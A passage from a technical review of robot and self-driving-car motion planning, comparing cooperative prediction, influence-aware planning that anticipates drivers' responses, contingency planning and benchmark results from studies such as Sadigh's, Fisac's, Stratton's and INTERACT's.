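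p_i(s) ∝ p_i′(s) exp(−E[r(s)])

Here s is one possible path and E[r(s)] is its expected collision risk. The planner updates each agent in turn until the distributions settle.

Suppose a robot and a person are approaching each other in a corridor and each can use the left or right side, as seen from one end. The risk r is 2 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. At first the robot has a 60% probability of choosing the left, and the person has no preference. After the first update, the person has a 60% probability of choosing the right, which raises the robot's probability of choosing the left. The updates repeat until the probabilities settle at 82% for the robot choosing the left and 79% for the person choosing the right. The chance that they choose the same side has fallen from 50% to 31%, and the planner still allows for the person choosing the left.

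This method differs less from Trautman's than it seems to. Its updates steadily reduce a single quantity, the sum of every pair's collision risk and everyone's penalty for making room. If ψ equals exp(−r) for each pair, that quantity is, apart from a constant, the divergence between a set of separate forecasts and the joint forecast, so the procedure searches for the separate forecasts that best approximate the joint one. It assumes much the same cooperation as Trautman's method but keeps more of the uncertainty.

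There can also be more than one equilibrium. If the risk in the corridor is 4 and neither side has a preference, one stable equilibrium has the robot on the left and the person on the right, each with 98% probability, and another has them swapped. If the robot plans for one and the person expects the other, both will step to the same side of the corridor. Replanning should usually resolve the conflict. But the robot follows the average of its own distribution, and averaging "pass on the left" with "pass on the right" gives a path straight ahead.

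In tests with four agents, the method computed a plan in 11 milliseconds, compared with a reported 509 for one of the fastest general-purpose game solvers. In 33 episodes based on recorded crowds, the robot collided with one pedestrian, while the route planner that the method builds on collided with 37 when used alone. The robot took only slightly longer to arrive, 19.0 seconds compared with 17.7. The recorded people could not respond to the robot, so frequent replanning seems to have made up for their lack of cooperation. The robot never froze, but each of the four rival planners, including one that ignored pedestrians, froze only once, so these episodes were a weak test of freezing.

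Sun and colleagues also ran ten demonstrations with a four-legged robot and between four and ten people in a 3 by 9 m space. The robot crossed without a collision every time. The participants were told to "treat the robot as a walking person or dog", which comes close to telling them to behave as the planner assumes. The demonstrations were meant to show that the system works on real hardware, and Sun and colleagues leave a proper comparison in real crowds to future work.

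Newer work has not closed that gap. *Deploying SICNav in the Field* (2025) describes a robot with an interaction-aware planner in the hallways, courtyards and pedestrian zones of a university campus in Munich, but calls its results preliminary. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) uses 20 simulated people who avoid each other but ignore the robot, so that a planner cannot succeed by forcing people to move aside. Because nobody reacts to the robot, the test cannot measure the benefit of predicting reactions. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* points out that few demonstrations test denser crowds than those used in development, so nobody knows how far their success extends to denser crowds.

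### A small room with two people at work

Stratton and colleagues tested the assumption of cooperation under more controlled conditions, with less encouraging results. Pairs of participants built towers of coloured blocks at six workstations around a square 3.5 m across, while a robot travelled between the workstations, supposedly to check on their progress. The researchers placed the piles of blocks so that people had to keep crossing the room. The analysis covers 80 participants, half at the University of Michigan and half at LAAS-CNRS, a research laboratory in Toulouse. Each pair completed five trials, which lasted about three and a half minutes on average. The robot used the same controller throughout, but with a different prediction model in each trial.

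The first model left people out. The second predicted that they would stand still, and the third that they would keep their current velocity. The last two allowed for cooperation. Human Scene Transformer, a neural network trained on recorded pedestrians, forecast the movements of the robot and the people together. CoHAN optimised their paths jointly and assumed that both sides would cooperate equally.

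Neither cooperative model clearly improved team productivity, which Stratton and colleagues measured by averaging how many goals per second the robot and each participant reached. CoHAN did better than the model that predicted people would stand still, but both cooperative models did worse than the one that ignored people. The results for comfort and smoothness were mixed. People moved more smoothly around the robot when it used the neural network than when it used the standing-still or constant-velocity model, and one participant said a person seemed to be controlling the robot remotely. With CoHAN, people took less direct paths than with any other model and reported more discomfort than with those two simpler models.

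Across the models, more accurate forecasts, measured by the average distance between predicted and actual positions, went with lower productivity for both the participants and the team. This is partly because the measure doesn't distinguish between kinds of mistakes. If a forecast underestimates someone's speed, the robot may pull out in front of them, but an equally large error in another direction might do no harm.

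To find out why cooperation helped so little, Stratton and colleagues estimated how much responsibility the robot and the people each took for avoiding collisions. The score is positive when one side changes course to avoid a future collision, zero when it does nothing, and negative when it steers further into the collision. In Toulouse, the robot averaged 0.18 and people averaged 0.02. In Michigan, the robot averaged 0.03 and people averaged −0.04, so on average participants there did not cooperate.

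This made CoHAN's forecasts less accurate. In Toulouse they were off by an average of 0.95 m, about the same as assuming that people would move at constant velocity. In Michigan they were off by 1.51 m, which was worse than the 1.44 m error from predicting that people would never move. Stratton and colleagues suspect that the robots' size was partly responsible. The Michigan robot weighed 24.5 kg and had a base about a third of a metre wide, while the Toulouse robot weighed 227 kg and was twice as wide. People often yielded to the big robot but ignored the small one and reached around it for their blocks. The small robot also sometimes got stuck in front of a workstation that someone needed. The two groups of people also differed in age and country, so size may not be the whole explanation.

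The robot and the people also competed for space. At both sites, people moved faster when the robot took a less direct route. In Toulouse, people took less direct paths when the robot moved faster, and they felt more discomfort when it moved faster and more directly. These are correlations, but they are consistent with the robot and the people getting in each other's way, so a robot that freezes less may simply be delaying people instead.

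### Why the results differ

In the dining hall study, the joint planner chose the robot's path and the people's paths together. Stratton and colleagues instead describe a predictor that uses the past positions of everyone, including the robot, and a controller that then compares 2,000 candidate robot paths. They don't describe any way for a candidate path to change the forecast. If there was none, even the cooperative models acted as fixed forecasts while the controller compared plans, and it could not account for a bolder path making people move. The researchers also switched off CoHAN's ability to back away when blocked. The experiment is therefore better evidence about cooperative prediction than about influence-aware planning.

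The crowds also differed in density. Two people in a 3.5 m square is 0.16 people per square metre. In the dining hall, the noncooperative planner was seldom unsafe in the thinnest crowds, and its problems became severe at densities of about 0.3 and above. Modelling cooperation helps little if a robot can already get through by waiting a second or two. Still, the small room was more cramped than its density suggests, because everyone kept returning to the same few workstations.

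What people were doing probably matters more than the number of people per square metre. A diner crossing the floor to the pizza counter can easily step aside and won't meet that robot again on the way. A participant building a tower has to reach a particular table, and if the robot is parked in front of it, giving way means stopping work. The participants also had five trials to learn that the robot was slow and would usually avoid them.

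The speed limit was 0.3 m/s in both studies, so robot speed doesn't explain the difference. The cafeteria trial didn't test a planner that ignored people, though one did very well in the small room, so it is hard to tell how much of the joint planner's success came from predicting cooperation and how much from continuing to move through the middle of the crowd. The operator walking a few metres behind may also have made the diners more careful.

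The two studies also measured success differently. The dining hall study counted emergency stops, while Stratton and colleagues measured goals per second, smoothness of movement and what people felt. A planner could prevent near-collisions in a packed room without making anyone more productive in a quiet one. Together, the results support modelling cooperation in dense crowds of passers-by, but give little reason to assume people will do half the work of avoiding a robot.

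Other observations also suggest that robots influence the people around them. Brown and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot's size and movement affected how people walked around it, and early observations of children who discovered that they could play with a robot's sensors. They also describe a "halting problem" in self-driving cars and robots, in which people cannot tell whether a stopped machine is yielding to them or stuck. A robot that stops to let someone decide may therefore get no useful response. In the dining hall, the joint planner kept the robot turning on the spot when it could not move forward, and Trautman thought this made its intentions clearer than a complete stop would have.

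A planner should therefore estimate how much each person will cooperate and keep checking that estimate. The initial estimate should be lower for a small robot among people at work than for a conspicuous one among people strolling past. The equal split in the head-on example would then be a starting guess, and the robot could move more than its 0.4 m before the person came too close.

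## Planning through a driver's response

Before a car merges, its planner has to predict whether the driver behind the gap would make room, because the car can't find out by waiting in its own lane. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, which Dorsa Sadigh and three colleagues published in 2016, describes a planner that makes this prediction. It assumes the other driver is pursuing their own goals, predicts how they would respond to each action the car could take, and picks the action that would get the most useful response.

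In the merge example, traffic moves at 15 m/s, every gap is 17 m long and the car needs 25 m. Suppose the driver behind the gap eases off at 1 m/s² for 4 seconds. Their speed drops to 11 m/s, and they cover 8 m less than they would have at a steady 15 m/s, which widens the gap to 25 m. If they then speed back up at the same rate, they lose another 8 m, so the merge delays them by about one second in total.

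### Learning what drivers want

The method starts with a reward function for human drivers, a formula that gives higher scores to driving that people prefer:

r_H(x, u_R, u_H) = w · φ(x, u_R, u_H)

Here x is the current state of the road, including each car's position, speed and heading. The robot car's steering and acceleration are u_R, and the human driver's are u_H. The features φ can include distances to other cars, lane boundaries and the edges of the road, as Sadigh explains in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*. The weights w represent how much drivers care about each feature.

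Nobody can observe the weights directly, so the researchers infer them from people's driving in a simulator, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. They assume that drivers usually choose well but sometimes don't, and that the probability of a sequence of actions grows exponentially with its total reward R_H:

P(u_H | x, w) ∝ exp(R_H(x, u_R, u_H))

They then look for the weights that make the recorded driving most probable. If drivers in some situation slow down 80% of the time and hold their speed 20% of the time, slowing down is four times as likely, so its reward must be higher by ln 4, or about 1.4.

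To plan, the car uses the driver's best response and maximises its own reward R_R through it:

u_H*(x, u_R) = argmax R_H(x, u_R, u_H), over u_H

u_R* = argmax R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R)), over u_R

This is a conditional forecast with all its probability on a single response. If a driver would slow down four times out of five, the forecast assigns slowing down a probability of 1.

The calculation is slow because every candidate action needs its own prediction. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues, 2018) therefore has each self-driving car model its influence on only one driver and treat everyone else's actions as fixed. In the merge example, this leaves out the driver behind the follower. If the follower loses 16 m and the car behind it holds its speed, the 17 m gap between them shrinks to 1 m. The driver behind has to slow down too,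 but the merging car's planner doesn't account for that delay.

### The gradient term

A planner can improve a plan in small steps. It calculates how its reward would change if it steered or accelerated slightly differently, then adjusts the plan in the direction that raises the reward. When the reward also depends on the driver's response, the change has two parts, which Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, write as

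dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H)(∂u_H*/∂u_R)

The first term is the change in the car's reward if the driver carries on as before. The second is the change that comes from the driver acting differently, and it lets the planner account for the car's influence on the driver. Its first factor is how much the car's reward changes with the driver's actions, and its second is how much those actions change in response to the car. A fixed forecast sets the second factor to zero, which makes the whole term zero.

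The second factor follows from the driver's reward function. At the driver's best response, no small change in their own actions would raise their reward, so ∂R_H/∂u_H = 0. This must remain true when the car changes its plan, which gives

∂u_H*/∂u_R = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

A driver who strongly prefers one speed will hardly respond, because the first part on the right-hand side is then small. A driver who is nearly indifferent between several speeds is much easier to influence.

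Invented reward functions can illustrate the effect on the merge. Let u be how far the car has drifted towards the next lane, from 0 in the middle of its own lane to 1 at the dividing line, and let a be the following driver's deceleration in m/s². The driver's reward is ua − ½a², so braking is unpleasant but becomes more worthwhile as the car gets closer. The driver's best response is a = u. The car's reward is a − ½u², so it benefits when the driver brakes and widens the gap, but is penalised for drifting.

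For the car, the first term of the derivative is −u, which favours staying in the middle of the lane. The second term is 1 × 1. They cancel out at u = 1, so the car drifts to the line, the driver eases off at 1 m/s², and 4 seconds later the gap is 25 m long. Without the second term, the car stays in the middle of the lane and the length of the gap doesn't change.

In principle, a designer could prevent this steering by setting either factor to zero. Removing the driver's response, ∂u_H*/∂u_R, brings back the fixed forecast. Removing the effect of the driver's actions on the car's reward, ∂R_R/∂u_H, is harder, because the car can't avoid hitting people unless its reward depends on where they go.

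### What the cars did

In simulation, the influence-aware car merged ahead of a human driver, relying on the driver to brake. A planner that treated the driver as a moving obstacle merged behind them instead. The influence-aware car also blocked two lanes to get a driver to move into a third, and at a four-way stop it backed up slightly so that the driver would go first. The optimiser found these manoeuvres by searching for actions predicted to produce the desired response. Sadigh and colleagues had not programmed any of them as signals.

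Anca Dragan, one of the method's developers, says in Nextgov's *These Robots Act Differently When You're Around* (2016) that backing up was the right thing for the car to do at a four-way stop, but that it would not have done so on a highway. According to the article, a car with a more sophisticated model would not back up if the other driver did not need a nudge or if backing up risked a collision.

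In the backing-up example, the designers chose the outcome and the optimiser found a way to produce it, so the planner was less inclined to influence people than the example can suggest. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes getting someone to go first or switch lanes as effects that the robot can target. The merge is more worrying, because a car rewarded only for reaching its own goal can still slow someone else down to get there.

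Lazar and colleagues wanted to use such manoeuvres to rearrange traffic on whole roads, so that self-driving cars could travel close together in platoons. In one example, a car slows down in front of a driver until the driver gets impatient and changes lanes. They acknowledge that optimising the car's reward can "implicitly *manipulate*" the driver's actions. An impatient driver probably wouldn't realise that the slow car was trying to move them, which makes this more covert than an ordinary merge. The benefits are limited. On a three-lane road, putting the cars in the best order raises capacity by at most 20% over the best assignment of cars to lanes without reordering, and reaching that limit would require cars with no length and platoons with no space between them.

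In the 2016 user study, people drove the other car, and the results suggest that the robot could get human drivers to respond as intended. Sadigh's later summary describes the resulting driving as more assertive, more efficient and "in many settings safer". The learned reward function therefore seems to capture enough of people's behaviour for the manoeuvres to work on them. But people supplied the training data in a simulator, where a misjudged merge doesn't hurt anyone. On a real road, they might give way sooner, or they might stop giving way at all once they learn that these cars always back down.

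The 2018 version also has the car estimate each driver's style or attentiveness as it drives. It can do this actively, by choosing movements that will reveal how the driver responds. The reward for such a movement is

H(b_t) − H(b_{t+1}) + λ r_goal

where b is the car's belief about the driver, H is the entropy of that belief (a measure of uncertainty), r_goal is the reward for pursuing the car's ordinary goal, and λ sets how much that goal counts. If the car thinks a driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted, the entropy is 1 bit. If it nudges towards the lane and becomes 90% sure that the driver is attentive, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. At an intersection, the same calculation makes the car inch forward to see whether it can go. According to *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, active probing significantly outperformed passive estimation. It could help a merging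 car find out whether a driver will cooperate before it commits itself, although the driver has to put up with being tested.

### Leading, following and equilibrium

Game theorists call this arrangement a Stackelberg game. The car moves first, as the leader, and the driver responds, as the follower. Lazar and colleagues use it to avoid an infinite regress, in which the car's best action depends on the driver's, which depends on the car's, and so on. They argue that this approximation works in practice because the car keeps replanning.

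Fisac and colleagues object that this approach treats the driver as a pure follower. It assumes that the driver knows the car's planned trajectory in advance and fully accommodates it, without trying to influence the car in return. They consider this unrealistic except over very short horizons.

In equilibrium planning, neither side leads. The planner alternates between finding the car's best reply to the driver and the driver's best reply to the car. This models interaction, but in each round the car treats the driver's current plan as fixed, which removes the second gradient term. As a result, the car never chooses an action for the change it would cause in the driver.

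A simplified merge with invented rewards shows the difference. The car can merge or stay, and the driver can yield or hold their speed.

| | Driver yields | Driver holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| Car merges | Car 10, driver −1 | Car −100, driver −100 |
| Car stays | Car 0, driver −1 | Car 0, driver 0 |

When the car plans as leader, it merges, because the driver's best response is to yield. Equilibrium planning has two stable solutions. Either the car merges and the driver yields, or the car stays in its lane and the driver holds their speed. If the search starts by assuming the driver will hold their speed, the car's best response is to stay, and the driver's best response to that is to keep holding their speed, so the search stays there. An equilibrium planner can therefore freeze even though it models the driver as responsive. To merge, it has to start its search from a plan in which the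 car is already moving over, or have some other reason to select the merging equilibrium.

### Looking further ahead

Fisac and colleagues' planner has two levels. The upper, strategic level plans 5 seconds ahead in half-second steps, using a very simplified model of the road. The smaller version of this model includes only the distance between the two cars along the road, their relative speed, and the robot car's sideways position. These three quantities form a grid of about 74,000 combinations, so the planner can work backwards from the end of the 5 seconds and calculate the long-term value of each combination. At each step, the human responds to the robot car's current action, with some randomness, and does not need to know the rest of the car's plan.

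The lower, tactical level plans the detailed steering and acceleration for the next half second. It also counts the strategic value of the position the car would reach, so it favours short movements that help the car later on. At this level Fisac and colleagues dropped the second gradient term and used repeated best replies instead, which took less computation and made the car less aggressive.

The planner was tested on a simulated two-lane highway with one simulated human driver. Both cars preferred the left lane. In the hard merge, the robot car started behind the human in the right lane. With the tactical level alone, the robot car overtook the human but never moved into the left lane. With either version of the full planner, it overtook and merged in front of the human.

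In the overtaking case, the robot car started behind the human in the left lane. The tactical planner accelerated, then braked and stayed behind. The full planner with the smaller grid assumed the human would stay in the left lane, so it moved right, passed at up to 39.94 m/s (almost 5 m/s above its target speed), and moved back.

A larger grid that also tracked the human's sideways position produced a different plan. The car first drove up close behind the human, who was predicted to move over, and changed lanes only if they didn't. This tailgating appeared even though the tactical level had no influence term, because the strategic value still depended on how the human would respond, so the planner could still favor putting pressure on them. Removing the influence term from the tactical level therefore does not guarantee that a car won't influence people's behavior.

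The car's objective strongly influenced this behavior. In these tests, its reward favored being ahead of the human and set a target speed slightly above the human's. Fisac and colleagues point out that planning with a game does not by itself make a car aggressive, and that designers can include other people's comfort and safety in the objective, as courtesy terms do.

They also tested whether planning further ahead would have been enough, by extending the tactical planner's horizon to 2 seconds and starting its search from several different manoeuvres. It still failed to overtake, with or without the influence term, which suggests that the way it modelled the human's reactions mattered as well as the length of its horizon. When they restored the term in the full planner, both versions tried to complete the hard merge before passing the human, and crashed. In some other situations, the term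 made no difference. These results come from a few scenarios with a simulated driver, so they show how these planners can fail but not how often they would on a road.

In each case, the car relies on a response that may not come. When the human drove at a steady 24 m/s, the tactical planner with the longer horizon had to brake abruptly because at every step it predicted that the human would accelerate as hard as possible for the next second. In the merge example, a driver who doesn't ease off leaves the car with 8 m less room than it needs. A planner that assumes the best response will merge anyway, but one that averages over an 80% chance of yielding gets an expected reward of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 and stays in its lane. With those rewards, merging is worthwhile only if the driver yields more than about 91% of the time. When Fisac and colleagues gave the planner low confidence in its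 model of the human, the car similarly stayed behind instead of overtaking.

### From rewards to learned reactions

Newer planners often learn people's responses from recorded traffic, without first working out what drivers want. In *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) generate 10 to 30 candidate trajectories for the car, each 5 seconds long. A neural network predicts how surrounding road users will move in response to each one, and the planner chooses the best using a cost function learned from human driving through inverse reinforcement learning. Sadigh and colleagues instead used inverse reinforcement learning to predict the other driver.

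Comparing two candidate plans under two forecasts has much the same effect as the explicit gradient term this method lacks, but in larger steps. If nudging into a lane makes the predicted driver slow down and staying put doesn't, the car can prefer the nudge for that reason. Huang and colleagues found that conditional forecasts improved both prediction and planning compared with forecasts that ignored the car's plan. They judged plans mainly by how closely the plans matched what human drivers had done. This is a reasonable test of ordinary driving, but it doesn't establish that other drivers would have responded as predicted.

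Making a conditional forecast for every candidate takes a lot of computation when a planner considers hundreds of slightly different paths. Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) reduce this computation in *INTERACT* by assuming that drivers respond mainly to what a car seems to intend, so two lane changes that differ by a few centimetres should get almost the same reaction. Their planner, also called INTERACT, therefore makes one forecast for each of five intents, such as merging early or staying in the lane at a lower speed.

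The planner first combines paths along the current and neighbouring lanes with five target speeds, then selects the five trajectories that differ most from one another. Each of these "anchors" covers 4 seconds. A model called SMART predicts the other vehicles' movements in half-second steps. After each step, the planner replaces SMART's prediction for the robot car with the next part of the anchor, so that SMART predicts how the other vehicles would respond to it.

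Distelzweig and colleagues call this exact conditioning, but it is closer to the "do" forecast that Tang and colleagues recommended, because SMART never receives the rest of the anchor in advance. The model could still have learned misleading patterns if the recordings left out cues that drivers responded to, such as indicators.

INTERACT then improves each anchor separately. It tries 24 variations at a time, keeps the best six, generates new variations around them, and repeats this ten times. The forecast for that anchor stays fixed, so this stage doesn't account for how each variation might change a driver's response. INTERACT can plan to influence the driver only through its choice among the five intents.

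SMART made its forecast for the original anchor, so the planner penalises variations that move too far from it. Without this penalty, the car made more progress, but its score for keeping a safe time to collision fell by more than 6 points in both sets of test scenes, because the planner was exploiting reactions that SMART had predicted for a different path.

### What the benchmarks show

nuPlan is a simulator based on recordings of real driving. The planner controls one car in a recorded scene, and in the reactive tests used here the other vehicles respond to it. Scores go up to 100 and take into account at-fault collisions, time to collision, staying on the drivable area, progress and comfort. One standard selection, Val14, has 1,118 scenes of 14 types. Dynamic-10 has 200 scenes that involve interaction with other traffic.

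interPlan adds harder, hand-made situations, such as getting round parked vehicles, reacting to jaywalkers and changing lanes in dense traffic. The commonly used set has 80 scenes. Another set contains 30 lane changes, divided equally between low, medium and high traffic densities.

PDM-Closed and PDM-Hybrid forecast that other vehicles will keep their current velocity. BIBeR, the planner from *Driving is a Game*, repeatedly calculates the best replies of the car and the other vehicles. The version shown here first filters its candidate plans using constant-velocity forecasts.

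| Planner | Val14 | Dynamic-10 | interPlan, 80 scenes | interPlan, lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTERACT | 93.18 | 94.65 | 58.29 | 89.07 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.12 | 91.50 | 41.88 | 61.55 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 92.11 | not reported | 41.61 | 61.72 |
| BIBeR with filter | 92.75 | not reported | 60.05 | 84.53 |

On the general scenes in Val14, INTERACT was only about 1 point ahead of the constant-velocity planners. Its lead over PDM-Closed grew to about 3 points on Dynamic-10 and more than 27 on the lane changes. It also led by about 10 points on Test14-hard, a set of difficult nuPlan scenes, but that comparison is unfair to PDM-Closed because the set was built by running PDM-Closed on 100 scenes of each type and keeping the 20 on which it scored lowest.

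INTERACT did not get the highest score on every benchmark. TerraZero, which learned to drive by playing against copies of itself and makes no explicit forecasts, scored 94.19 on Val14 and 70.87 on the 80-scene subset of interPlan. On the full set of 335 interPlan scenes, INTERACT scored higher, with 79.11 to TerraZero's 71.31.

INTERACT's large lead over PDM-Closed in lane changes may not come only from modelling other drivers' responses, because the two planners also differ in how they generate and improve plans. Distelzweig and colleagues tested the forecast's effect by changing only that part of INTERACT. With constant-velocity forecasts, its lane-change score fell by 3.79 points to about 85.3, still almost 24 points higher than PDM-Closed. With learned forecasts that ignored the car's plan, the score fell by 4.36 points, mostly because the car made slower progress.

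On Test14-hard, the conditional forecast did no better than the learned fixed forecast, which scored 0.14 points higher. Using a constant-velocity forecast lowered the score by 1.24 points. Even the lane-change result is uncertain, because one scene out of 30 can move the average by more than 3 points.

The planner's other parts made at least as much difference. Removing the anchors lowered the lane-change score by 12.19 points, and removing the refinement stage lowered it by 4.95. With either fixed forecast, the car still passed the benchmark's basic progress test in all 30 lane-change scenes. Modelling the drivers' responses got the car further along its route, but it did not need such a model to avoid getting stuck.

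## Ways to keep moving without modelling influence

INTERACT's lane changes suggest that good planning can make up for much of what a fixed forecast leaves out. Researchers have tried this approach in crowds as well as on roads, and one early attempt dealt with the forecast's growing uncertainty.

### Counting on later observations

A robot's forecast of where someone will be in five seconds is vague, but the robot will see that person many more times before the five seconds are up. Du Toit (2010), in *Robot Motion Planning in Dynamic, Cluttered, and Uncertain Environments*, pointed out that planners ignored this future information. Du Toit and Burdick, in *Robot Motion Planning in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments*, include it in the plan. This is possible because how much an observation shrinks a Kalman filter's covariance depends on the sensor's accuracy, not on what it detects, so the planner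 can calculate how uncertain its forecast will be after observations it hasn't made yet.

Suppose again that the robot knows a person's velocity with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s. Without further observations, the standard deviation of the person's position reaches 1.5 m after five seconds. If the planner assumes it will observe the person's position every half-second, each time with an accuracy of 0.1 m, the standard deviation stays below 0.2 m, even if the velocity estimate never improves.

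Capping uncertainty can free a robot in a sparse crowd, but it stops helping once the real gaps are too small. For example, a robot might face a row of people walking towards it, each 0.5 m wide, and need a 0.9 m gap plus two standard deviations of clearance from each person. Without the cap, it can plan to pass between two neighbours in five seconds' time only if their centres are at least 7.4 m apart. The cap reduces this to 2.1 m. Even with perfect knowledge of their paths, the robot would need 1.4 m, and the three people in the corridor are only 1 m apart.

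The cap also describes only the information the robot will have. People can still end up 1.5 m from where the planner expected them, so the robot needs enough space to adjust when it detects the difference.

### Looking less far ahead

Reactive planners barely use forecasts. The best-known, the dynamic window approach, lists the speeds and turning rates that the robot can reach in the next moment, discards those that would lead to a collision, and scores the rest on clearance and progress. According to *TASC*, it checks them against a static snapshot of the surroundings, so it treats a walking person as stationary.

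In the Caltech dining hall, Trautman and colleagues found that a reactive planner of this kind failed above 0.55 people per square metre. In a thin crowd the robot usually has to avoid one person at a time, so a late swerve is enough, but in a dense crowd the free space in the snapshot has often closed by the time the robot gets there. Trautman argued that nearly every existing navigation algorithm resembled either this planner or the noncooperative one, which would extend the trial's findings to all of those algorithms. That was a broad claim, because a robot can use a fixed forecast in many ways that the trial didn't cover.

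One way to keep a robot moving is to change how far ahead its planner predicts. With a very short horizon, the planner detects conflicts too late. With a long one, it predicts so many conflicts that the robot may stop. *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to choose the horizon at every step. A neural network first classifies each nearby person as cooperative or uncooperative from their recent path. The policy then picks a horizon, and the planner assumes everyone keeps their current velocity for that long.

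In simulations with 20 people who never reacted to the robot, the adaptive planner reached its goal in 87.6% of runs, collided in 11.6% and ran out of time in 0.8%. The best competing planner, GST-RL, a learned planner that predicts people's paths, succeeded in 82.8%, collided in 10.0% and ran out of time in 7.2%. The adaptive planner succeeded more often because it had far fewer timeouts, although it collided slightly more. It also spent 26% of its time steps closer to someone than the safety distance, compared with 13% for GST-RL, so it probably kept moving partly by passing closer to people.

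This planner also models influence to some extent. Although its forecasts ignore the robot's plan, it keeps a smaller margin from people it has classified as cooperative, because it expects them to adapt. Success rose to 96.4% when half of the 20 people adapted. Shi and colleagues left tests separating the effects of the horizon and the margins for a later version.

### Preparing for more than one outcome

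Sometimes the forecast is uncertain because a person may do one of several quite different things. A driver at a junction, for example, may go straight on or turn across the robot car's path. A planner that looks for a single path that is safe in every case has to avoid everywhere the driver might be, even though the driver can only be in one of those places.

Contingency planning gives the car a shared first segment followed by a separate branch for each possibility. The planner looks for the combination that minimises

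J_shared(s) + Σ p(λ) J(b_λ, λ)

where s is the shared segment, λ is one thing the driver might do, p(λ) is its probability, and b_λ is the branch prepared for it. The shared segment must be safe whatever the driver does. Each branch only has to be safe for its own λ.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the driver will turn off before reaching the car and a 40% chance that the driver will cross in front of it. Under a single safe plan, the car brakes at once and loses 6 seconds in either case. Under a contingency plan, it continues for another second at a speed from which it can still stop. It then loses no time if the driver turns off, but brakes harder and loses 7 seconds if the driver crosses, for an average loss of 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 seconds. The car saves time on average by delaying the decision until it has more information, even if the driver never notices the car.

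In *RACP*, Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2024) tested a contingency planner on a simulated overtaking manoeuvre with 30 starting positions for the other vehicle. It completed the manoeuvre in an average of 3.8 seconds without a collision. A single plan that had to be safe for everything the other driver might do never completed it. A planner that prepared only for the driver's most likely action took 3.7 seconds on average but sometimes crashed. At a simulated T-junction with two other vehicles, the contingency planner covered an average of 91 m, compared with 83 m for the single safe plan, but it stopped closer to other vehicles and braked harder.

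The method depends on the car learning the driver's intention before the branches separate. At the T-junction, the planner looked 5 seconds ahead and branched after 2.4 seconds. When Mustafa and colleagues moved the branching point to 2 seconds or less, the planner sometimes could not find a path within its risk limit and had to take the least dangerous one available. If the branching point is at the end of the plan, the car is back to a single path.

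At least one branch must also give the robot a way through. If the three people in the corridor stay side by side in every predicted case, the robot can only prepare to turn round.

These results also benefited from some influence modelling. The probability of each branch depended on the car's own plan, because the prediction model assumed that the other driver would tend to avoid a collision. In one run, the car swerved towards the other vehicle's lane, found no safe path and went back. On its second attempt, the other vehicle slowed down and let it in. With fixed probabilities, the car would keep the advantage of deciding later but lose whatever it gained by planning around the other driver's response.

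### More candidate plans

On the road, a planner can also get stuck because it never considers the manoeuvre it needs. In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (October 2025), Distelzweig and colleagues compared the effects of better forecasts and better candidate plans. They started with PDM-Closed, the constant-velocity planner that scores about 92 on Val14.

Better forecasts could hardly have improved that score. In a version of the test where the other vehicles replayed recordings, PDM-Closed scored 92.8 with constant-velocity forecasts, 93.8 when the researchers gave it the vehicles' true future paths, and 41.1 without any forecast. The planner therefore needs a rough forecast of where other vehicles are going, but assuming constant velocity works almost as well as using their true paths.

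This makes sense for a benchmark that is mostly ordinary lane following. The vehicle ahead usually keeps about the same speed for a few seconds, and when it doesn't, the planner detects the change and replans before the error matters much. Few scenes require another driver to adjust to the car, so a forecast that assumes no one will adjust seldom hurts the car's performance. PDM-Closed also chooses between its candidates with a formula very similar to the benchmark's own scoring rule, which must help its score.

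On interPlan's harder scenes, PDM-Closed scored only 42. Its 15 candidates all followed the current lane, so it could not have planned a lane change however good its forecasts were. Distelzweig and colleagues kept the constant-velocity forecasts and added candidates that moved into other lanes on the route. The score rose to 59 with 30 candidates and to 64 with 60. Giving PDM-Closed 60 candidates of the original kind raised its score only to 43. Much of the shortfall that looked like a forecasting problem was due to the missing lane-change candidates.

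The simulated traffic made this easier. Other vehicles followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a rule that keeps a safe distance from the vehicle in front, so a vehicle slowed down if it needed more space after the car moved in front of it. The planner benefited from this without having predicted it. A real driver might instead accelerate to close the gap.

The study doesn't show that modelling influence is useless, because the planners that modelled it used their forecasts badly. One of them, DTPP, predicts how others will respond to each of its candidate plans. Its interPlan score fell from 37 with its own predictions to 25 when the researchers gave it the responses that the simulated vehicles would actually make, although it collided less often.

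### Going with the crowd

A robot in a crowd can also look for a route that doesn't require anyone to make room. *Frozone* identifies the people who are on course to cross the robot's path, predicts where they will be shortly afterwards, and draws a boundary around those positions. The robot then turns by the smallest angle that keeps it out of this zone. The paper reports more than 80% less freezing than with earlier methods, but the method is designed for crowds of up to about one person per square metre. According to the paper, freezing is hard to avoid completely in denser crowds unless people cooperate.

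Other robots follow people. Henry (2010) described an early method in which a robot tracked the people around it and followed those heading towards its goal, using hand-tuned rules. HiCrowd, the 2026 method from Zhu and colleagues, learns whom to follow. During training, software groups people who are close together and moving in a similar way, and the robot is rewarded for staying near a group and matching its speed and direction. The trained policy picks a point, and an ordinary planner with constant-velocity forecasts steers the robot towards it for ten steps before the policy picks another.

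Oncoming people make room for a group moving through a crowd. A robot following the group can use that space, so it needs less influence of its own. This works best when someone is going in the same direction as the robot.

Zhu and colleagues also built an artificial crowd in which two streams of people walked in opposite directions at constant velocity. In one version, nobody reacted to the robot, so a constant-velocity forecast was exactly right for everyone the robot could see. A planner that headed straight for the goal still collided in 9% of scenes, compared with 1% for HiCrowd. Both planners used the same forecasts, so the difference came from their choice of route.

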